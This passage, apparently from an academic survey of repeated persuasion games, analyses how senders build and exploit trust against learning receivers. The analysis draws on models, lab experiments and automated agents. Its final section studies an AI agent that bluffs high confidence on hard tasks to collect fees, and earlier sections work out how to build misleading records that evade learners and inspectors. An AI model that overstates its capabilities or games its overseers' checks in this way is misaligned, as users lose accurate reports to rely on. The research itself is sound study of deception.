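Ratings can also be too high because the people who do leave them are generous. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' ratings of sellers had risen substantially over time in five online marketplaces. They think raters who don't want to harm the seller feel pressure to give above-average ratings, which raise the average and so increase the pressure on later raters. In an earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), they attributed at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise in one marketplace to lower standards and some of the rest to greater satisfaction. When that marketplace introduced a new form of feedback, raters were candid while it was private, but scores started to rise once it became public.

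This is good evidence that public scores overstate sellers' quality, but it doesn't show that buyers believe the scores. In the 2017 model, whether feedback counts as "bad" depends on what later trading partners infer from it. Buyers who know that almost every seller has a high score may treat a slightly lower one as a warning. They would then be partly correcting the score, which would reduce the gain that Arcaklioglu and Eksin calculate. Data on ratings alone can't show how much buyers correct it.

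A platform can also make the correction for its buyers. Nosko and Tadelis constructed a measure of seller quality that accounts for buyers who left no feedback. In a controlled experiment, eBay used this measure, which buyers couldn't see, to give better sellers more prominence. The results indicated that platforms can benefit from doing so. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, a platform that posted a fully corrected score would eliminate the seller's gain even if every buyer still took the score at face value.

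## Receivers that learn from past frequencies

Arcaklioglu and Eksin's buyers accept a posted score without question. A buyer can also keep her own record of how often a seller's favourable messages proved true and choose whatever would have worked best so far, without a theory of the seller's motives. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, call such a player a count-based learner, whose choice depends only on how many times the other player has taken each action, not on their order. Anyone who knows the learner's rule can predict its response to any record, and may be able to profit by building up a misleading one.

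### A buyer who keeps count

Suppose the buyer in the base game learns the state after every round, and follows the message "good" as long as at least half of the "good" messages so far were true. (She also follows the very first one.) She never buys when false messages outnumber true ones, so the bad phones she buys can exceed the true "good" messages by at most one. If G of the phones are good, the seller can sell at most G good phones and G + 1 bad ones:

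sales ≤ 2G + 1

G averages 0.3T over T rounds, so no plan can average more than 0.6 + 1/T sales per round, whatever the order of honesty and lies. The table compares some plans.

| Seller's plan | Long-run sales per round |
|---|---|
| Lie about every bad phone | 0 |
| Never lie | 0.30 |
| Lie whenever the buyer would believe it | 0.43 |
| Lie at a constant rate of 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Lie only while true "good" messages outnumber false ones | 0.60 |

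The naive seller in the first row makes only about 4.4 sales in total, however long the game lasts. The seller in the third row is more careful but still lies when the record is level. The lie sells one phone, but the buyer then ignores the next true message, so the seller loses a sale it would have made without the lie.

A seller gains nothing by building trust first. Suppose it is honest about the first 50 of 100 phones, makes 15 sales, and then lies about every bad phone while it has a lead. It sells about 38 phones in a row before the lead runs out, and then about 7 of the last 12. That makes about 60 sales, roughly as many as a seller makes by using each lead as soon as it has one.

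A seller that lies at a fixed rate just below 3/7 also gets a long-run average close to 0.6, but the average approaches that level slowly. At a rate of 0.4, chance often puts false messages ahead of true ones, and the buyer ignores the seller for about 700 rounds on average before true messages stay ahead. A seller that watches the record avoids those rounds, but its long-run average is hardly any higher.

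### Where a misleading record pays

Ahmadi and colleagues compare two totals. One is the most a player can earn from any sequence of actions against a given learner. The other is the total from earning the commitment payoff in every round, with the best fixed mixed strategy as the announced rule. They call the difference the deception bonus:

deception bonus = best total from any sequence − T × commitment payoff

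In the base game, a bonus measured in this way is at most one sale.

Their main learner chooses the action that would have earned the most in total against all of the other player's past actions. Computer scientists call this rule empirical risk minimisation, or follow the leader. The buyer who keeps count follows this rule.

One of their games works like hiding a coin in the left or the right hand. The guesser wins 1 from the hider for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one, or can pass for a prize so small that it only matters in a tie. If the hider announces a strategy in advance, the hider can do no better than choose each hand half the time. The guesser then passes, and the hider earns 0. Against a follow-the-leader guesser who starts with the left hand, the hider does better by alternating hands, starting with the right.

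| Round | Past record (left, right) | Guesser | Hider | Hider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | guesses left | right | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | guesses right | left | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | passes | right | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | guesses right | left | 1 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | passes | right | 0 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | guesses right | left | 1 |

The last two rows repeat for the rest of the game, so the hider earns 51 in 100 rounds, all of it a deception bonus.

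The phone seller can't do this because it wants the same action from the buyer every time. Each lie the buyer believes uses up a lead that only a good phone can restore, and good phones are scarce. The hider loses nothing while the guesser passes, and it restores its lead in those rounds. It also gains from a wrong guess in either direction. If the guesser couldn't pass, the hider would win every round.

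The bonus is zero if one of the learner's actions is best whatever the other player does, because no record can then change the learner's choice. In other games it can be arbitrarily large, for instance if the hider has an extra action with an enormous payoff when the guesser passes.

A player can need to plan ahead to profit from a learner even when there is no deception bonus. In another of their games, a player who always takes the best immediate reply earns 1 per round. If the player alternates between a worthless action and a profitable one, the learner's response raises the profitable action's payoff to, say, 10, for an average of 5 per round. But an announced mixture that uses the worthless action just over half the time earns almost as much, because the learner responds to it in the same way.

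The preparation can also be very long. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which the learner makes its one damaging mistake only when the scores of its other actions cancel exactly. If there are four preparatory actions, the player needs 12,901 rounds to reach the payoff, and no short repeating pattern works.

Finding the best sequence is therefore hard in general. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that even coming within a constant factor of the best total against follow the leader is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every game would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient method. Coming within T^α of the best total is also NP-hard for any α between 0 and 1. Both results apply even in zero-sum games, where one player gains exactly what the other loses.

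Small games are much easier because only the counts of past actions matter. A player with two actions and 100 rounds has 2^100 possible sequences but only 5,151 possible sets of counts, so a computer can work through them one by one. The player doesn't need to know the learner's rule if the learner remembers only a fixed number of rounds, its rule is on a known list, and some harmless action clears its memory. The player can then experiment and still secure at least about half of the best total payoff in a long game.

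### Regret and swap regret

Follow the leader has a weakness that other learning rules avoid. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, measures a learner by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned per round by taking one fixed action throughout. If u(a, t) is what action a would have earned in round t, and aₜ is the action the learner took, then

regret = (1/T) × [max over a of Σ u(a, t) − Σ u(aₜ, t)]

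A no-regret learner is one whose regret tends to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the other player does.

The buyer who keeps count doesn't meet this standard. Suppose the seller's "good" messages are alternately false and true. The buyer believes each false message, because she has seen equally many true and false ones so far, and then ignores the true message that follows. She is wrong every time, although she would have been right half the time if she had always bought. This hurts her without helping the seller, who makes at most 0.3 sales per round.

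Hartline proves that every deterministic learner has this problem, since an opponent who can predict its choice can always make that choice wrong. A learner can solve it by randomising. Under the exponential weights rule, it takes each action with a probability that rises with the action's past payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its expected regret after n rounds with k actions is at most 2√(ln k / n), or about 0.017 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

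Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that in zero-sum games, no plan earns noticeably more than the commitment payoff against a no-regret learner. A guesser who used exponential weights would limit the coin-hider's payoff to about 0 per round.

Ahmadi and colleagues measured the deception bonus against follow the leader in random games, with 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus stayed low in games with independently drawn payoffs and was much larger in zero-sum games. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and in zero-sum games it also grew with the number of actions. They suggest that deception tends to be worthwhile in competitive settings and brings little where both players can gain. But a no-regret learner is safe in zero-sum games, so the large bonuses there reflect the predictability of follow the leader as much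 as the conflict of interest.

Outside zero-sum games, a no-regret learner may still be vulnerable. A stronger standard, swap regret, asks how much the learner would have gained by replacing each of its actions with another, for example by taking action 3 every time it took action 2 and leaving the rest alone. If π(a) is the replacement for action a, then

swap regret = (1/T) × max over π of Σ [u(π(aₜ), t) − u(aₜ, t)]

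A learner with no swap regret has done nearly as well as any fixed action would have, both over the whole game and within each group of rounds in which it took the same action.

### What a sender can get from a learning receiver

Lin and Chen apply these standards to communication. Their receiver keeps a separate record for each message, and the sender makes no commitment. Cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion become the same problem, because the receiver responds to what each message has meant in the past, not to the sender's current incentives. In the base game, cheap talk earns the seller 0 from a buyer who reasons about the seller's motives, but nearly 0.6 in the long run from a no-regret buyer.

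The seller can secure this with a fixed lying rate, knowing only a limit on the buyer's regret. It should lie a little less than three times in seven, so that following the advice clearly benefits the buyer. Let s be her average gain per round from following it, which is 0.3 − 0.7ℓ. If her regret is at most δ, she can ignore at most a share δ/s of the "good" messages, so the seller earns at least

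(0.6 − s)(1 − δ/s)

The best choice is s = √(0.6δ), which gives the following results.

| Limit on the buyer's regret | Best fixed lying rate | Sales per round the seller can count on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 0.0001 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Even small mistakes by the buyer can therefore lose the seller many sales, but mistakes in the seller's favour gain it far fewer. A buyer with swap regret of at most δ buys at most about 0.6 + δ phones per round. Lin and Chen proved that this asymmetry is general. The sender can fall short of the commitment payoff by an amount proportional to the square root of the receiver's regret, but can exceed it only by an amount proportional to the swap regret. The limit on the gain holds even if the sender knows the receiver's algorithm and changes its reporting rule over time. This limit can fail if the receiver has private information,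 as bidders in an auction do.

A receiver with no regret but substantial swap regret may lack this protection. Lin and Chen show this for "mean-based" learners, such as exponential weights, which nearly always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far. The following version of their example uses three messages and two equally likely states, A and B.

| Receiver's action | Receiver's payoff in A | Receiver's payoff in B | Sender's payoff in A | Sender's payoff in B |
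|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on B | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The sender wants the receiver to abstain in state B. A receiver who understood the reporting rule would abstain only if B seemed no more likely than A, and the sender would then gain nothing on average. The commitment payoff is therefore 0.

The sender can do better against a mean-based learner over 1,000 rounds. In the first 500 rounds, it sends message 1 in state A and message 2 in state B. The receiver learns to bet correctly, and the sender earns about 0. In the last 500 rounds, the sender sends message 1 in state B and a new message, message 3, in state A.

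By then, message 1 has accompanied state A about 250 times. Betting on A in those rounds has earned a total of 25, and betting on B would have lost 250. The receiver keeps betting on A until losses use up the 25, which takes about 25 rounds, and then abstains, because the total for betting on B stays negative almost to the end. The sender earns 2 in each of about 225 rounds, or 0.45 per round over the whole game. In Lin and Chen's proof, where the receiver's payoff from a correct bet on A can be even smaller, the sender's average approaches 1/2.

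The receiver ends the game with almost no regret, since no single response to message 1 would have earned more than 0 over its 500 uses. But the state was B every time the receiver abstained, so betting on B in those rounds would have earned it another 225, which makes its swap regret about 0.225 per round. The sender gained nothing during the honest half of the game, but that half gave message 1 a record that the sender could exploit later.

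This plan needs a receiver with at least three actions. Deng and colleagues proved that with two actions, a learner with no regret also has no swap regret. The learner could replace its past choices in only three ways, by taking the first action throughout, taking the second throughout, or exchanging the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two replacements. The phone buyer can only buy or refuse, so if her regret after each message tends to zero, no plan earns the seller more than about 0.6 per round in the long run.

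### Buyers who doubt the announced rule

A receiver can also test whether the sender's messages are informative. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025), the sender commits to a fixed reporting rule, but short-run receivers don't fully trust it. They compare it with the possibility that the messages are pure noise, sent with the same overall frequencies. To do this, they use the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the record if the messages are noise divided by its probability under the announced rule. They stop listening when it exceeds a threshold α.

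Ko's example of a seller and buyers uses the same numbers as the base game. Under the 3/7 rule, a buyer expects a true "good" message in 30 percent of rounds and a false one in another 30 percent. If the messages were noise, she would expect 18 and 42 percent. Each good phone she buys therefore multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.18/0.30 = 0.6, and each bad phone multiplies it by 0.42/0.30 = 1.4. After a "bad" message she doesn't buy, so she never learns the state, and the factor stays the same.

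With a threshold below 1.4, trust ends if the first phone anybody buys is bad, which happens half the time. Trust can't recover, because buyers who have stopped buying learn nothing more about the phones. In Ko's simulations with a threshold of 1.39, the probability that buyers were still listening fell to about 0.32. At that point the seller makes about 0.19 sales per round, fewer than the 0.3 it would make by being completely honest. An honest seller always passes this test, because buyers buy only good phones from it and each one lowers the factor.

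For a very patient seller, complete honesty beats the 3/7 rule until the threshold reaches a value between 1.6 and 1.7. Ko's simulations suggest that an intermediate degree of honesty can do better than either, and that the best rule becomes more honest as buyers become quicker to doubt. If buyers demand strong evidence, they are unlikely to doubt a seller who follows the announced rule, because the Bayes factor then averages 1 and the chance that it ever exceeds α is at most 1/α. With a threshold of 10, the seller would still average at least 0.54.

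Ko found that the problem disappears if the action the sender wants doesn't reveal the state. Suppose a traffic authority puts up signs warning of speed checks, some of them false. Drivers who slow down never find out whether the police were there. When there is no sign, drivers speed and meet no police, which confirms that the signs are informative. Drivers therefore never see evidence that would make them stop trusting the signs, so the authority can indefinitely use the best rule it could have committed to. If every action reveals the state, receivers may doubt a true rule for a while, but they almost surely come to believe it again.

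Ko's seller can't depart from its announced rule, so these buyers punish bad luck, not dishonesty. Their test would work poorly against a seller that could depart from the rule. Since a good phone lowers the Bayes factor by more than a bad one raises it, the seller could sell about 1.5 bad phones for every good one, lying only when another bad sale wouldn't push the factor over the threshold. It would make about 0.76 sales per round, compared with 0.6 from the buyer who only checks that half the "good" messages are true. Buyers who compare the announced rule only with pure noise can't tell that the seller is lying more often than it said it would.

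### A receiver who inspects

All these receivers wait to see how things turn out. In Lukyanov (2025), *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, the receiver instead chooses each round whether to trust the sender or pay to inspect, and only an inspection shows whether the sender was truthful. The sender sees whether she inspected, and a detected lie ends the relationship.

Both players are long-lived, and each has a reputation. The sender may be honest by nature, and the receiver may be a vigilant type who inspects every time. Let μ be the probability the sender assigns to the receiver being vigilant, and let ρ be the probability that a strategic receiver inspects. The sender then expects an inspection with probability μ + (1 − μ)ρ. An inspection raises μ by Bayes' rule, much as an honest admission raises trust in a sender.

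One round without an inspection reduces μ to 0 permanently, because the vigilant type inspects in every round. A single lie destroys a reputation for honesty in the same way in Sobel's model.

In a simplified case, Lukyanov works out how much inspection is needed to make a strategic sender indifferent between truth and lying. A lie gains it B immediately. If an inspection exposes the lie, the sender loses a future worth B per round, or B/(1 − δ) in total from the next round on. The two balance when the chance of an inspection is

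(1 − δ)/δ

The required probability of inspection is about 11 percent with a discount factor of 0.9 and about 5 percent with 0.95, so little inspection is needed to deter a patient sender. With a factor below 0.5, even certain inspection would not be enough. If the factor is 0.9 and the sender initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the receiver is vigilant, a strategic receiver needs to inspect only about 6 percent of the time. If she does inspect, the sender's belief that she is vigilant rises from 5 to 45 percent (0.05/0.111), which is more than enough to deter a lie in the next round. She may then be tempted to save the cost of another inspection, which would reveal that she is not vigilant.

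In the equilibria Lukyanov describes, the receiver inspects when her trust in the sender is low, and the sender lies when it doubts her vigilance. She inspects over a wider range of beliefs when lying is more profitable, and over a narrower one when inspections are more expensive. Her belief in the sender's honesty changes only when she inspects, so a long period without inspections does not improve the sender's reputation.

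Inspections become rarer as they keep finding the sender truthful, so a strategic sender has more chances to lie undetected once it has built up trust. Lukyanov expects detected violations to cluster after bursts of inspection, and argues that a fixed period of mandatory inspections after a lie can deter lying as effectively as ending the relationship does.

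## Laboratory experiments with human senders and receivers

Sobel's receiver works out exactly how often an enemy would lie, while Arcaklioglu and Eksin's buyers simply believe the score. To find out how people reason, Ettinger and Jehiel had 417 subjects, mostly students, play a version of Sobel's game in a Paris laboratory.

### Waiting for the round that counts

Each sender-receiver pair played 20 rounds under the rules of the two-round example of Sobel's model. A human sender earned 100 points times the square of the receiver's error. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other.

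Ten receivers at a time faced eight human senders and two computers that always told the truth. They played five games, with partners drawn at random each time. Receivers knew that one sender in five was a truthful computer and that human senders lied in about half of all rounds. The experimenters fixed this rate by giving each human sender a quota of 9, 10 or 11 false messages per game. In the baseline version, they didn't tell receivers that human senders gained from receivers' errors.

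In equilibrium, 14 percent of human senders would tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. They would earn about 238 points in the first five rounds, the same as those who lied earlier. In the experiment, 28 percent did this, and they earned 361 points on average, compared with 292 for senders who lied in one of the first four rounds.

This worked because most receivers trusted a clean record too much. A receiver who had heard four true messages was slightly more likely to be facing a human about to lie than a computer, so her best guess in round five was close to one half. But the average guess was only about 0.29 away from the message, almost the same as in round four. Among these receivers, a trusting group of 57 percent never moved their guesses further from the message through round five. Only 24 percent, the cautious group, did the same through round four and then guessed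 further from the message in round five. Over the first five rounds, the cautious group earned 695 points on average and the trusting group earned 615.

### Receivers who reason from averages

Ettinger and Jehiel explain this with a theory of deception they published in 2010, in which some players know how others behave on average but not how that behaviour depends on the situation. Such a "coarse" receiver knows that human senders lie half the time and assumes they are equally likely to lie in every round, whatever has happened before.

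She still applies Bayes' rule, but to the wrong model of the sender. A computer always sends a true message, and she thinks a human does so half the time, so each true message doubles the odds that she is facing a computer. These odds start at 1 to 4 and reach 4 to 1 after four true messages. She then believes the sender is human with probability 0.2, so she puts the probability of a lie in round five at only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The table compares her with an equilibrium receiver, again assuming that the sender has not lied.

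| Round | Coarse receiver's belief that the sender is a computer | Distance of her guess from the message | Distance in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

In round five, the equilibrium receiver becomes more cautious because she realises that any human sender who has not yet lied will lie then, while the coarse receiver is at her most trusting.

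A sender who waits until round five to lie earns about 441 points from a coarse receiver in the first five rounds, while one who lies immediately earns about 236. The theory also includes rational receivers, who imitate coarse ones for four rounds so that the sender doesn't notice the difference, and then guess one half in the fifth. Waiting earns only about 161 points against them, but it is still the sender's best plan if rational receivers are rare enough.

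Ettinger and Jehiel assume that a quarter of the subjects in each role are rational and the rest coarse. Coarse senders don't see that a message affects later trust, so they lie at random half the time. The theory then predicts that 27 percent of human senders will tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. This prediction agrees with the data, but the agreement doesn't test the theory, because they chose the share of one quarter to match the senders' behaviour. The same share's fit to the receivers, 24 percent of whom grew cautious, is more impressive.

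The payoffs fit less well. With this mix of receivers, senders who waited should have earned about 371 points, close to the actual 361, but those who lied earlier should have earned about 235 and actually earned 292. One likely reason is that some receivers who had caught a lie did not guess one half afterward, although both theories assume they would. Scattered guesses benefit an opponent because the loss is squared.

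### Changing the rules, and learning from a betrayal

Ettinger and Jehiel also ran four variants of the game.

| Version | Senders who waited and lied in round five | Equilibrium prediction | Coarse-reasoning prediction | Receivers who grew cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28% | 14% | 27% | 24% |
| Only 10% of senders are computers | 25% | 7.5% | 27% | 25% |
| Round five counts ten times as much | 19% | 18% | 27% | 30% |
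| Receivers know what human senders want | 19% | 14% | 27% | 25% |
| Game ends after round five | 5% | 14% | 27% | 18% |

The theory of coarse reasoning clearly does better in the first two rows. In the third, the share of senders who waited almost exactly matches the equilibrium prediction. Ettinger and Jehiel point out that a heavier fifth round should make waiting more common in equilibrium, but waiting became less common. They suggest that the heavier round caught receivers' attention and that senders anticipated this.

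Ettinger and Jehiel acknowledge that neither theory explains the last row. Senders behaved much as if choosing at random, which would produce the tactic about 3 percent of the time. In equilibrium, removing the last 15 rounds should not affect the first five. But this version also had no quota of false messages, and receivers learned the average lying rate only after their first game, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

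The quota favours coarse reasoning in the baseline because it fixes the average lying rate, and the instructions give receivers this average but not the timing of the lies. To reason coarsely, a receiver only has to apply this one statistic to every round. Outside a laboratory, few people receive such a figure, and a sender can stay honest for longer than 20 rounds.

Being deceived made some receivers more careful. In the last two baseline games, 30 percent of receivers whom a sender had previously deceived in this way grew cautious in round five, compared with 3 percent of other receivers. The effect was stronger when receivers knew what human senders wanted, with shares of 60 and 17 percent in the last two games of that version, though the samples were small.

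In that version, waiting also stopped being more profitable than lying earlier. Senders who waited earned 375 and 386 points in the first two games, compared with 298 and 257 for those who lied earlier. In the last three, the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly, as equilibrium theory predicts. Ettinger and Jehiel argue that deception can still persist in practice because inexperienced people keep replacing experienced ones.

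### Sellers who milk a good rating

The receivers in the Paris experiment were people who could learn, so it is hard to tell how well the senders planned. Mir Djawadi, Fahr and colleagues (2018), in *Maintaining vs. milking good reputation when customer feedback is inaccurate*, avoided this problem by having a computer play the customers. All 206 subjects at a German university played sellers, who chose between high and low quality in each of at least 40 rounds. They sent no messages, but delivering low quality at a high price exploits trust much as a lie does.

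High quality cost the seller 50 Taler, the experimental currency, and low quality cost 35. Each customer left a positive or negative rating, which was sometimes wrong. The price depended on the last three ratings and ranged from 45 Taler if all were negative to 75 if all were positive.

A positive rating instead of a negative one raises the price by 10 Taler in each of the next three sales, or 30 in total. High quality costs 15 Taler more, so it pays only if it raises the chance of a positive rating by more than 50 percentage points. A new rating has the same effect on later prices whatever the other ratings are, so a seller should either always supply high quality or never supply it, regardless of the current record. This is the related result that Arcaklioglu and Eksin cite.

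Mir Djawadi and colleagues nevertheless expected some sellers to "milk" their reputations by supplying low quality when their ratings were good and returning to high quality when their ratings fell. The table shows the choices of the 164 sellers whose behaviour clearly fitted one strategy.

| Positive ratings for high quality | Positive ratings for low quality | Average gain from supplying high quality once, in Taler | Always high quality | Always low quality | Milking |
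|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 12 | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| 95% | 30% | 4.5 | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| 70% | 5% | 4.5 | 62% | 8% | 30% |
| 70% | 30% | −3 | 51% | 14% | 34% |

Overall, 47 of the 164 sellers milked their reputations. Almost all of these supplied low quality when their last one, two or three ratings were all positive, and returned to high quality after a single negative one. The most common mistake in the last row was always supplying high quality, which half of those sellers did even though low quality would have earned them more.

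Mir Djawadi and colleagues estimate that milking cost sellers an average of roughly 220 Taler (€2.20). The design implies a smaller loss for most of these sellers. Supplying low quality in a quarter of the 40 rounds would cost a seller about 120 Taler in the first row and 45 in the second and third. Such small losses gave subjects only a weak reason to work out the best policy. The experiment is good evidence that alternating between building and exploiting trust appeals to people, but weaker evidence that they would do it if it cost them a lot.

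### Six automated travel agents

The hotel-review game reverses the arrangement, with human receivers and automated senders. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023) released it as a mobile app and describe it in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*. An automated travel agent sees seven real reviews of a hotel, with their scores, and shows the text of one to the player, who decides whether to go. A hotel is good if its average score is at least 8 out of 10. The payoffs are those of the base game, with a hotel visit in place of a purchase.

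Each game had ten rounds, and after each round the player learned whether the choice had been right. Players moved on to the next agent once they scored enough points in a single game (8 to 10, depending on the agent), and they could try as often as necessary. The data cover 87,204 decisions by the 245 players who beat all six of their agents. Of these players, 210 faced one set of agents and 35 faced another.

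The 2023 paper sorts the agents' strategies into four classes: simple, quality-dependent, history-dependent and complex, which depends on both quality and history. The terms "naive", "stationary" and "adaptive" come from a follow-up that uses the larger group's data, *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024). A strategy is naive if the choice of review depends on neither the hotel's quality nor the history, stationary if it depends only on quality, and adaptive if it depends on the history.

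| Agent | Review it shows | Class in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | always the best | naive |
| Average | always the one closest to the average score | naive |
| Honest | the best for a good hotel, the worst for a bad one | stationary |
| Ambiguous | the best for a good hotel, a mildly negative one for a bad one | stationary |
| Choice-based | depends on whether the player went last time, with a harder sell after a refusal | adaptive |
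| Points-based | depends on the hotel's quality and the player's points so far | adaptive |

These classes differ from the ones used for the phone seller. Greedy is naive in both senses, because it makes the strongest immediate pitch and ignores later trust. Average is meant to build trust, so it isn't naive in the sense used for the phone seller, but it follows one fixed rule throughout, as do Greedy, Honest and Ambiguous.

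Greedy persuaded people to go more often than any of the other five agents did. *Designing an Automatic Agent for Repeated Language based Persuasion Games* (2021), an earlier study of a similar game, had warned that a receiver would probably come to see an agent that oversells as unreliable. But according to Shapira and colleagues, the greedy strategy worked well against people in that study too.

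Greedy's apparent success may be partly explained by its having much less persuading to do than the naive strategy has in the base game, where it earns nothing against a buyer who understands it. Only 30 percent of phones in the base game are good, whereas about half of the hotels were, so a player who learned nothing from the reviews would do about equally well by always going or never going. Greedy's reviews were also genuine, and even the best review of a bad hotel may contain a warning. Players went to the hotel in about 58 percent of all rounds.

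Greedy's success is also little evidence about building trust and then exploiting it, because neither adaptive agent did that. The agent that came closest was in the smaller group's set and showed the best review if the player had gone in the previous round and an average one otherwise.

Players responded differently to Honest than to the other five agents. Shapira and colleagues predicted people's choices using two kinds of simulated players, those who judged only the tone of the current review and those who could also consider the history. The tone-only simulation gave better predictions for people facing Honest, while the simulation with history did better for each of the other agents. The researchers argue that once players trusted Honest, they only had to read whether the review was favourable.

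Receivers didn't always reward past good advice. In *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (2020), where people also played the travel agents, receivers were more likely to choose a hotel if they had chosen one in the previous round. But the higher the feedback score they saw in that round, the less likely they were to choose a hotel in the next, which is the opposite of what would happen if good outcomes simply made them trust the agent more.

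Players in the app improved with practice, becoming more likely to make the right choice as they approached the game in which they beat an agent. Some of this improvement follows from the way the games were lined up, since the last one was by definition a success. Leaving out everyone who gave up also probably makes the players look more capable than the average user.

### Small stakes and assigned motives

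Subjects earned an average of €15.45 in Paris and €12.50 in the German experiment. The hotel players competed for a place in a $100 lottery or for half a point on a course grade. Larger stakes might make receivers more careful, but they would also make a well-timed lie more profitable. When Ettinger and Jehiel doubled the weight of round five, slightly more receivers grew cautious and fewer senders waited to lie. This changed the importance of one round relative to the others, so it doesn't show what people would do if the whole game were worth a month's salary.

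Subjects could also plan around the end of these short games, or around a high-stakes round announced in advance. A broker or a shop usually doesn't know when its most valuable opportunity to deceive will come, so it has to decide whether to exploit receivers' trust now or wait for a better opportunity that may never arise. None of these experiments tested that decision.

Assigning roles removes another source of honesty. Ettinger and Jehiel note that senders in one-round experiments tend to reveal more than theory predicts, perhaps because some dislike lying, and that receivers may be more credulous than predicted. Their human senders received points for harming the receiver and had to send about ten false messages, so nobody could be honest throughout. The experiment therefore shows when people lie if they have to, but not how many would have built up trust and then kept it.

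*When Agents Lie* (2026) studies the same kind of behaviour in language models instead of human subjects. It examines deception in three repeated games, one based on the El Farol problem, in which each player decides whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded.

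## Language models as senders: the Confidence Game

Ettinger and Jehiel gave their human senders a quota of lies and could only infer what those senders expected to gain. Researchers who use a language model as the sender need no quota, and they can tell the model exactly what it knows and ask for its choice thousands of times. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) does this with a game in which an AI agent reports how likely it is to complete a task. The agent does not commit to a reporting rule beforehand, unlike the model senders in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

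### An agent that reports its own chances

In each of two rounds, a user has a task, such as adding a feature to a piece of software. She can do it herself, which always works, or delegate it to the agent, which may fail. In the version used for the experiment, a completed task is worth 1 to her, the effort of doing it herself lowers her payoff by 0.50, and the agent charges 0.10 whether or not it succeeds. She therefore delegates if she thinks the agent's chance of success is above 60 percent.

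The agent has an 85 percent chance of success on an easy task and a 15 percent chance on a hard one, and only the agent knows which it faces. An able agent finds 80 percent of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20 percent easy. The agent reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent always reports the truth, so, unlike Morris's adviser, it can't distort its reports to protect its reputation. A strategic agent maximizes the number of fees it collects. In the terms used for the phone seller, the agent is the sender, the state is whether the task is easy, and the user is a receiver who remembers the past but considers only the current task.

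The user is unsure of both the agent's ability and its honesty, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates to it. Lukyanov's receiver also has to act to learn about the sender, but she does so by checking rather than by taking the risk of trusting.

### Why the user can't count on honesty

Suppose the user expected every agent to report truthfully. She would take high confidence to mean that the task was easy, and because 15 percent of easy tasks fail anyway, she would attribute any failure to bad luck rather than dishonesty. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing by failing. The claim would even improve its reputation for ability. If she initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that the agent was able, reporting high confidence would raise that to 80 percent, and reporting low confidence would lower it to 20 percent.

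If the user expected only truthful reports, the agent could therefore lie without damaging its reputation, so truthful reporting can't be an equilibrium. As with Bénabou and Laroque's adviser, a failure damages the agent's reputation only if the user already expects some lies.

### When the agent overstates its confidence

In the last round the agent has no reputation left to protect, so it claims high confidence on every task if doing so can get it hired. In the first round it has to consider how a failure would affect its chance of being hired again. The table shows the user's beliefs after she delegates on a report of high confidence, if she expects strategic agents always to report high confidence. She initially gives the agent a 50 percent chance of being able.

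| Initial belief that the agent is honest | Result of the task | New belief that it is honest | New belief that it is able | Expected chance of success if it reports high confidence again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | success | 46% | 75% | 68% |
| 50% | failure | 13% | 36% | 45% |
| 90% | success | 88% | 79% | 81% |
| 90% | failure | 57% | 58% | 62% |

In the first row, success makes the agent look more able but slightly less honest, because strategic agents report high confidence more often than honest ones.

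An agent that starts at 90 percent can fail and still get hired in the second round. It loses nothing by bluffing, so it claims high confidence on every hard task, no matter how patient it is.

An agent that starts at 50 percent loses the second fee if it fails. A bluff on a hard task earns the first fee for certain and the second with a probability of only 15 percent. An admission earns nothing now, but only honest agents are supposed to make one, so it secures the second fee. The agent therefore bluffs on every hard task if the first fee is worth more than 0.85 times the second. (The second fee can be worth more than the first because it stands for the rest of a longer relationship.)

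A more patient agent must sometimes admit that a task is hard. Suppose the second fee is worth three times the first, and both initial beliefs are 50 percent. In equilibrium the agent bluffs on about 65 percent of hard tasks. If it bluffed less often, an admission would be weaker evidence of honesty. Since an admission also makes the agent look less able, the user would refuse to hire it afterwards. When the agent bluffs at the 65 percent rate, an admission leads her to think it is 74 percent likely to be honest and 20 percent likely to be able, which makes her indifferent about hiring it if it later reports high confidence. In that case she hires it 48 percent of the time, just enough to make the agent indifferent between bluffing and admitting.

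The equilibrium strategy is naive when trust is secure or the agent is impatient, and adaptive otherwise. Once an agent is patient enough to sometimes admit that a task is hard, more patience changes only how readily the user hires the agent, not how often it bluffs.

### When the agent understates its confidence

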